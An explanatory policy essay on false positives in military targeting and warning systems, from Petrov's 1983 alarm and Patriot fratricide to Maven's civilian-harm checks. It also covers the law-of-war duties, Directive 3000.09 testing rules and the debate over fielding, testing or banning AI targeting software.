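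On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The cause was apparently sensor clutter, as sunlight reflecting off high clouds looked like the flames of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm. He told the journalist David Hoffman in 1999 that he had doubted the United States would begin a war with only five missiles, and that he had not fully trusted the new system. Ground radars later confirmed that no missiles were coming.

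In each case, people compared the alarm with another source or with what a real attack would look like. A rough calculation shows how much a second source can change the assessment. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and the system detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm once in 1,000 days. After an alarm, the chance that the attack is real is about 1%. If a separate radar that detects 95% of attacks detects nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,000.

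The daily chance of attack is a guess, and people raise it in a crisis. Petrov's alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that Soviet commanders had mistaken for an American spy plane. If an officer believes that the daily chance of attack has risen to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm suggests a 50% chance that missiles are on their way. False alarms are therefore most dangerous when each side already expects the other to attack.

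Responding faster would weaken the protection that a second source provides, because its data often take longer to arrive. Ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, many minutes after a satellite has detected the launch.

### Costs beyond the mistaken strike

#### Wasted weapons and wrong counts

In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircrews reported destroying about 80 Iraqi mobile Scud missile launchers. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (Keaney and Cohen, 1993), an official American study, could not confirm that any had been destroyed. Most of the objects they hit were apparently decoys or vehicles such as tanker trucks, which resembled launchers on radar and infrared screens. These attacks used up weapons and flying time while the real launchers kept firing.

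At 90% precision, 100 of every 1,000 missiles fired at reported launchers would be fired at something else. At roughly $2 million per Tomahawk, those 100 missiles would cost $200 million. Crootof cites experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents in Afghanistan and found that misidentification caused half of all harm to civilians. They also found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. Better planning could explain both trends, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that taking care over targets makes a force less effective.

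A commander who believed the Scud claims would also have thought that few launchers were left. Other errors make an opponent look stronger than it is. At a Moscow air display in 1955, the Soviet air force reportedly flew some of its new bombers past twice, and American observers counted them as different aircraft. US intelligence then forecast a fleet of several hundred, and the United States sped up production of its own B-52 bombers. Photographs from U-2 spy planes later showed that the Soviet fleet was far smaller. Software could mislead planners in the same way if it counts a launcher twice because it appears in two images, or adds up reports without correcting for a known false-positive rate.

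#### Attacks on one's own side

The 2003 Patriot errors nearly led to a battle between American units. Two days after a Patriot shot down the Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. This false positive caused a second one, when the F-16's equipment warned the pilot of a hostile missile battery. The pilot fired an anti-radar missile, which damaged the Patriot's radar but hurt nobody. Two automated systems that respond faster than people can call each other could keep exchanging fire.

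#### Alarms that nobody believes

Frequent false alarms lead operators to ignore true ones. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship had a receiver that could sound an alarm when a missile's radar locked on, but the crew had silenced it because harmless signals kept triggering it. *Vincennes* was in the same waters 14 months later. Its crew knew that *Stark* had reacted too slowly, which may have made them quicker to mistake an airliner for an attacking aircraft.

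Experiments show a similar loss of trust. *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that most participants answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true. If launcher reports are right 8.3% of the time, and operators act on a random 8.3% of them, a system that detects 90% of launchers leads to action on only 7.5% of launchers. Because of the false positives, operators would then miss almost as many launchers as they would with the system switched off.

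Operators usually do better than that if they have time to look for signs that a particular report is true.

### Can AI prevent such errors?

Analysts could also use software to find reasons not to strike. Palantir has demonstrated a tool that searches for schools, hospitals and housing near a proposed target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* explains that users choose the search distance and data sources, but the search always includes the US military's No Strike List of protected sites. Since that list can be out of date, Palantir wants to add newer sources such as phone locations, social media and reports from aid workers. A separate tool can mark civilians that AI detects in such material, for an analyst to confirm or reject.

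After the Minab strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that reviewers missed, according to Bloomberg's investigation. Some targeting experts also propose automatically comparing target lists with public maps.

Such checks make good statistical sense. Suppose 34 of 1,000 targets are stale entries, and a check catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag 27 stale entries and 48 sound ones, so analysts would have 75 targets to review, more than a third of them correctly flagged. Reviewing a false flag takes perhaps an hour of an analyst's time, whereas missing a stale entry could lead to the destruction of a school. The base rate is also much higher here than in a search for launchers across open country.

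The check has to supplement human review, though. Suppose analysts working alone would catch half of the 34 stale entries, leaving 17. If the software catches only 30% and analysts check only what it flags, about 24 remain. The reported expectation that Maven would flag problems at Minab suggests this is a realistic danger.

| Method | Stale entries left out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Analysts alone, catching 50% | 17 |
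| Software alone, catching 80% | 7 |
| Software alone, catching 30% | 24 |
| Analysts and software, catching 50% and 80% independently | 3 |

The sources also have to be independent. A map check can reveal a converted building only if somebody has updated the map, and software that uses the same outdated database as the planners will repeat their errors. An opponent could also mark a command post as a school on a public map, so a flag should lead to a closer look instead of an automatic veto. At Minab, a working link between two databases, a much simpler measure, might have been enough. An analyst had already found the school, and the link could have shown the planners that finding.

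Retired general David Deptula welcomes the new tools but doubts that they would suit a war with China, which would involve thousands of targets a day and enemy commanders in deep bunkers far from civilians. A Pentagon official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that speed would put civilians at much higher risk in such a war, and that jamming could send weapons off course. Minab supports the official's worry about speed, since the war with Iran also involved a huge target list and one of the military sites had a school next door.

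There is still little evidence that these checks work. Public descriptions cover demonstrations and added features, but omit the share of civilian buildings that the software catches and the share of valid targets that it wrongly flags. Both would be fairly easy to measure. To measure the first, testers could take several hundred former military buildings that are now schools, clinics or housing, give the software the old database entries, and count how many it flags. Just Security proposes a related pass-or-fail test: targeting software must not recommend a strike when a protected emblem such as the red cross is present.

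Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that no one checks the answer after a strike, whoever made the decision. He also said that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

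## Who must check these systems, and what do the rules require?

The law obliges armed forces to try to prevent civilian harm, even though they may rarely ask for software that does so. The main treaty is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It imposes duties on the people who plan attacks and acquire weapons, but it doesn't set a permitted error rate. Test results can help show whether those people met their duties.

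### Duties in the law of war

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 36 | Determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances |
| 48 | Distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military ones, and attack only the military ones |
| 50 | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian |
| 52 | In case of doubt, presume that a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is not in military use |
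| 57 | Do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and call off the attack if it turns out not to be |

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including the United Kingdom, Australia, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed, so it binds none of the three main parties to the 2026 war in Iran. All three are still bound by customary law, the rules that states generally follow and regard as legally required. These rules include the duties to distinguish and to take feasible precautions.

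The rules on doubt about a target's status and on weapons review are less settled outside the treaty. The Pentagon used to deny in its law-of-war manual that customary law required a presumption of civilian status, but in 2023 it revised the manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. States disagree about whether customary law requires weapons reviews. The United States conducts them under its own policy.

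States that joined the treaty also have some latitude in interpreting it. When the United Kingdom ratified it in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. It also declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and does not override the commander's duty to protect their own troops.

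### From a test result to a legal judgement

Lawyers judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time, which includes the software's error rate. In the earlier search, where one object in 1,000 was a launcher, only 8.3% of launcher reports were correct. A commander who knew this could hardly argue that a launcher report alone removed all doubt about a barn. If a thermal camera could check the barn within minutes, Article 57 would seem to require the check, unless the delay created a greater danger.

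An independent second check raised the share of correct reports to 89%. No article sets out whether that is enough. That depends on how urgent the threat is, what further checks are possible and who is nearby. A fixed percentage would also be hard to apply, because the software's precision differs from district to district.

A lawyer needs to know what share of the system's reports point at civilian objects, and the false-positive rate does not show this either. Suppose that 9,000 of the 9,990 false reports in that search pointed at civilian objects and 990 at other enemy military vehicles. Then 9,000 of all 10,890 reports, or 83%, pointed at something civilian. Mistaking a tank for a launcher spoils a force estimate, but attacking the tank does not breach the duty to distinguish. Tests that count only right and wrong labels do not separate these two kinds of error.

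A mistaken strike is not automatically unlawful. A commander who checked carefully and was still wrong may have met the duty to take precautions, but one who ignored a known error rate would struggle to argue that. Testing can therefore increase a commander's legal exposure as well as reduce it, because the commander can no longer claim not to have known the error rate.

A weapons review under Article 36 takes place before the armed forces adopt the weapon. Reviewers can reject a weapon if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective. To review a drone that chooses its own targets, lawyers need its error rates in the conditions where it will operate. If every test flight was over farmland without snow, they have no evidence of how the drone performs over a snow-covered town and could reasonably limit their approval to farmland.

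Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, argue that tests should cover the whole working arrangement: the model, its data, the screen, the operators, the chain of command and the pace of work. They write that without such tests, a state cannot establish that the software supports the judgement and verification the law requires. They also point out that new technology can raise the legal standard. If software makes an extra check quick and easy, the check becomes feasible, and a commander who skips it has a weaker defence than one who never had the software.

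Their argument about testing goes further than the treaty's text, which does not prescribe any test. It follows more naturally from Article 57, since a commander can't judge whether a check is reliable without some evidence of how often it fails.

### Does targeting software count as a weapon?

States have not settled whether a recogniser that only lists launchers on an analyst's screen needs the review. A drone that selects and attacks launchers is clearly a weapon, but the list harms nobody until a person acts on it, so a state could treat the recogniser as intelligence equipment and skip the review. The opposing argument is that the list shapes what the armed forces attack, which makes the software part of a "means or method of warfare".

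The duties to distinguish, verify and take precautions apply to an attack no matter how a state classifies the software used in it. But the commander who must meet these duties may have only minutes to decide. In a weapons review, lawyers and engineers have months and can send the software back for more tests.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The second group includes weapon systems that find, identify and prioritise possible targets for the operator. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. Its test rules may therefore cover a recogniser on an armed drone but not the same recogniser on an unarmed one,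 even if both lead to the same strike.

Software that plans operations is even harder to classify. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that combine incoming data and propose courses of action to commanders. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software-run kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

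That would close the gap, but a definition this broad could also cover maps, weather forecasts and translation software. A narrower definition, covering only software that nominates or ranks targets, would still include the functions in which a false positive does the most harm.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive requires "rigorous" verification and validation and "realistic" testing, whichever acquisition route a weapon takes. The tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. They must also show that the weapon finishes an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon can't do so, it must stop or request the operator's input.

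The directive contains no numerical error rate. It requires developers to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This standard is flexible because a gun that defends a ship against missiles and a drone that hunts trucks need different limits. But an outsider can't tell from the wording alone whether a false-positive rate of 1% would pass.

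The directive leaves numerical thresholds for others to set. Under it, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees research priorities, which include setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The under secretary also oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all parts of a weapon except the AI. For the AI, the under secretary works with the chief digital and AI officer on testable requirements based on the department's ethical principles, one of which is reliability. The chief digital and AI officer also issues guidance on how to test the AI.

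Three senior officials must also approve autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. The main exemptions are for semi-autonomous weapons and for supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks. Patriot, which shot down two allied jets in 2003, would probably qualify for the second exemption, but the testing rules would still apply.

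The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the testing rules. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, records that Congress has since passed a provision on notification of such waivers.

An updated version needs another senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Developers must also show that they can retrain the AI quickly on new data. These two requirements are in tension because each quick correction produces a version with less test evidence.

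#### A revision under way

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the January 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from that week, argued that building human control into the systems would do more than better definitions.

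The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it keeps the testing requirement. It also orders standard test methods within 120 days and includes plans for an AI test range if money is available. Its definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, whereas the directive requires only that AI be robust "according to design requirements". If testers adopted the memorandum's definition, they would have to test the launcher-finder in snow even if its intended operating conditions excluded snow.

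Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, discuss a policy that makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for AI. The public therefore depends on what the Pentagon chooses to disclose. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the review process to particular weapons.

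Congress may write the existing review process into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June, that would do this and add criteria for testing. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection, and the Pentagon would have to maintain a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository could be the most useful part for false positives, because there is rarely a public record when an analyst catches a misidentified barn in time.

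### Why the Pentagon's testers gave up on comprehensive testing

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems advises government teams on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. It states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components and gives these reasons:

| Reason in the guidebook | What it could mean for a launcher-finder |
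|---|---|
| Outputs are unpredictable in practice | Nobody can tell from the design which barns it will report |
| Small changes in input can change the output | A launcher found in a sharp image may vanish in a slightly blurred one |
| Some models are complex and opaque | Engineers can't inspect a written rule for "launcher" |
| Models have very many parameters | A vision model may have hundreds of millions of them |
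| Outputs depend on the training data in complex ways | Adding images of one country can change the results in another |

The guidebook says that, unlike such models, software that follows rules written by people poses no new problems for testers. Written rules are easier to inspect, but they can still be unsafe, as Patriot's attack on the Tornado showed.

The guidebook's remedies include involving testers from the start of development and supplementing physical tests with mathematical proofs. Testers who are involved early can reject an untestable requirement, such as "no false positives in any weather", before it enters a contract.

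The guidebook also calls for test results to influence how the armed forces plan to use a system. If tests show that a recogniser's reports are reliable only where launchers are common, planners could restrict its use to areas that other intelligence has already singled out. That may reduce false reports more cheaply than another year of training.

General acquisition rules determine when a programme has to test and who approves the result, but not how many independent scenes are needed to test a neural network or how much of an old test still counts after retraining. The guidebook covers such questions, but a contractor has to follow it only if the contract or another rule requires it. Its first edition leaves the emerging problems of generative AI to later editions, although the Maven Smart System already uses large language models.

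### A smaller test office

Operational testing follows developmental testing and shows whether troops can use a finished weapon under realistic conditions. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation has overseen this testing for more than forty years, independently of the programmes that develop the weapons. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered the office to cut its civilian staff and drop functions that were redundant or not required by law.

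*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that this had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its 2025 list. The remaining officers told the auditors they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They saw a greater risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

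Other cuts made their work harder. A halt to a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspace hindered oversight of classified programmes. Officers also worried that the armed services might use the faster "middle tier" acquisition route to avoid certain tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of such programmes, and whether the Pentagon needs its own store of digital test data instead of depending on a contractor's.

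Some of this evidence comes from officials who would benefit from a larger office, and the auditors did not count defects that went undetected or examine AI separately. Still, the loss of specialists should matter more for AI than for most equipment, because a reviewer has to notice problems such as test images that came from only a few sites. The draft Senate bill would make this office responsible for checking AI weapons against adaptive enemies, yet the administration's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

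The Pentagon's centre for civilian protection also shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025, according to the department's own account, cited by Shoker and Dorsey. The department claims that the centre built a layer of civilian information for Maven and an AI assistant, which together cut the time needed to validate such information by 97% in an army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey note that nobody has independently verified this claim, and that saving time does not show the information was more accurate.

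Meanwhile, the Pentagon is buying autonomous systems faster. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a new drone command to begin initial operations. Fewer testers may therefore have to check more systems.

### How the United Kingdom differs

The United Kingdom is a party to Additional Protocol I, which obliges it to review new weapons. Military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre carry out the reviews. They do not normally publish the results, so outsiders usually do not know what error rates the reviewers saw.

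American and British policies describe human control differently. The American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. A 2022 British policy paper calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Neither phrase specifies how long a person must have to look at a target or what independent information the person needs.

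The American Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, while the British Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI (JSP 936, published in November 2024) covers AI throughout defence. JSP 936 therefore covers software that only recommends targets, even if lawyers decide it is not a weapon. Both directives rely on risk assessments instead of one numerical limit for all systems.

The United States has stronger formal arrangements for independent checking than the United Kingdom, which has no close equivalent of the Pentagon's operational test office. That office reports every year to both Congress and the defence secretary. The American advantage is smaller if the office no longer has enough staff to examine the systems on its list.

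### Field early and learn in use

American officials argue for speed because AI can protect troops and enable precise operations that reduce harm to civilians, while opponents develop their own systems without similar restraint. By this argument, delay also harms people. Human analysts misread the video in Kabul, and the crew of the *Vincennes* misread correct data, so keeping people in their present role doesn't guarantee safety. Supporters can also argue that a test range never reproduces a war, and that only use reveals what the enemy will do. For example, Maven's developers learned to find tanks in snow after Russia invaded Ukraine.

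Suppose analysts working alone misidentify 5% of the targets they approve, and analysts with software misidentify 3%. Over 1,000 strikes, delaying the software for more tests would mean 20 more mistaken strikes. But if the software also raises the number of strikes to 10,000, mistakes rise from 50 to 300. In this example, total mistakes rise if the force strikes more than about 1.7 times as many targets. Advocates of speed can reply that hitting more targets may end a war sooner, but this is hard to measure.

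Learning in use also requires someone to find out which reports were wrong, and that is often impossible behind enemy lines. Running the software on live data while analysts work without seeing its output provides much of the benefit with less risk. Developers can then compare the software's output with the analysts' findings and investigate disagreements before anyone acts on a report.

In a letter to the Pentagon about the planned update of Directive 3000.09, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that allies might restrict American bases or overflights after an incident with a hastily fielded weapon (Gallego, 2026). An opponent would then have a reason to trigger such an incident, for instance by feeding the software misleading signals. Gallego also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including fire that follows a mistaken targeting recommendation.

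### Require independent evidence first

Shoker and Dorsey want states to have to show that a system can work within the law before deploying it, rather than wait for evidence of harm. Independent examiners would audit the system's technical performance and how people use it, and the public would get enough information to scrutinise the result. They argue that commercial tests would not be enough, because AI companies mostly test in static conditions and do not measure how tired officers behave under pressure.

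This demand is more realistic when the claim is narrow. As calculated earlier, about two weeks of error-free field trials could support a claim that the false-positive rate is below 1% in one stated condition. A commander could then use the launcher-finder over snow-free farmland in daylight, and testers could add other conditions one at a time. A recogniser approved this way would still raise false alarms, but the commander would have some idea how many to expect.

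The best objection to limiting these systems to the conditions they were tested in is that fighting can move beyond those conditions. If an army advanced from farmland into a town and its software had been tested only on farmland, the commander would have to switch it off just when the troops were under most pressure. Test evidence from before the war may also be out of date, and an opponent who demands less proof could gain an advantage. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia fielded a drone in February 2025 that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator.

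Advocates of testing can answer that, instead of switching the software off, a commander could keep it running and require stronger confirmation for each report, or knowingly accept a higher risk and record who accepted it. Cleared examiners can work inside classified programmes, so secrecy need not prevent independent testing. Independent testing takes time, though, and a shortage of examiners lengthens the delay.

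### Prohibit some uses

The evidence that the second group demands may never exist for some uses, most clearly nuclear attack warning. No developer has images of a real surprise attack to test detection on, and a single false positive could be catastrophic. The draft Senate bill would bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has also proposed a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, but the committee left that ban out of the bill.

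Supporters of wider bans apply similar reasoning to machines that select people. Testers may lack ground truth for these machines, as the dispute over Lavender showed. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. Many campaigners also object on ethical grounds, and better test results would not answer those objections. The Congressional Research Service (2026) gives ethical concerns as the reason for appeals for regulation or a ban.

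One reply is that nobody can prove human officers misjudge a nuclear alarm less than once in a million times either, and a ban would not improve their accuracy. In 1983, however, Petrov could doubt the satellite warning because he had reasons that the system did not use. A ban on automatic launch preserves an officer's chance to doubt a warning, but it does not stop software from giving the officer bad information.

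A broad ban could also prohibit useful defences. Incoming missiles may leave too little time for a person to approve each interception, and a gun that fires automatically can save a ship's crew. States might instead ban autonomous weapons only against particular targets or in particular settings, but they would first have to agree on which uses to ban. The Congressional Research Service notes that there is no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security names disagreement over definitions as one reason why, by July, states had not agreed on the binding treaty that the UN had hoped for by 2026.

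### The disputed facts

Part of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk soldiers should bear to spare civilians. But people with the same values could still choose different policies because they expect different answers to factual questions.

| Disputed fact | What the case for early use assumes | What the case for tests or bans assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people or machines misidentify more targets | Software already improves on tired analysts | Its advantage disappears in new conditions |
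| Whether analysts catch the software's errors | They reject most of them | At high speed, they approve many |
| Whether armed forces learn from mistakes in use | Errors come to light and developers correct them | Many errors leave no evidence, and updates add new ones |
| Whether faster targeting reduces civilian harm | Better information makes each strike more precise | More strikes and less checking outweigh any gain |
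| Whether test results carry over to war | Adequate testing is slow and still misses surprises | Narrow tests predict enough to be worth the delay, except in some uses |

Shoker and Dorsey contrast official claims of precision with Airwars' count of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran during the first 40 days of the war. They also report that the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 340 a day. The death toll makes claims of precision harder to accept without evidence, but it does not show how many people would have died without the software, or how many died because a target was misidentified rather than because they were near a correctly identified one.
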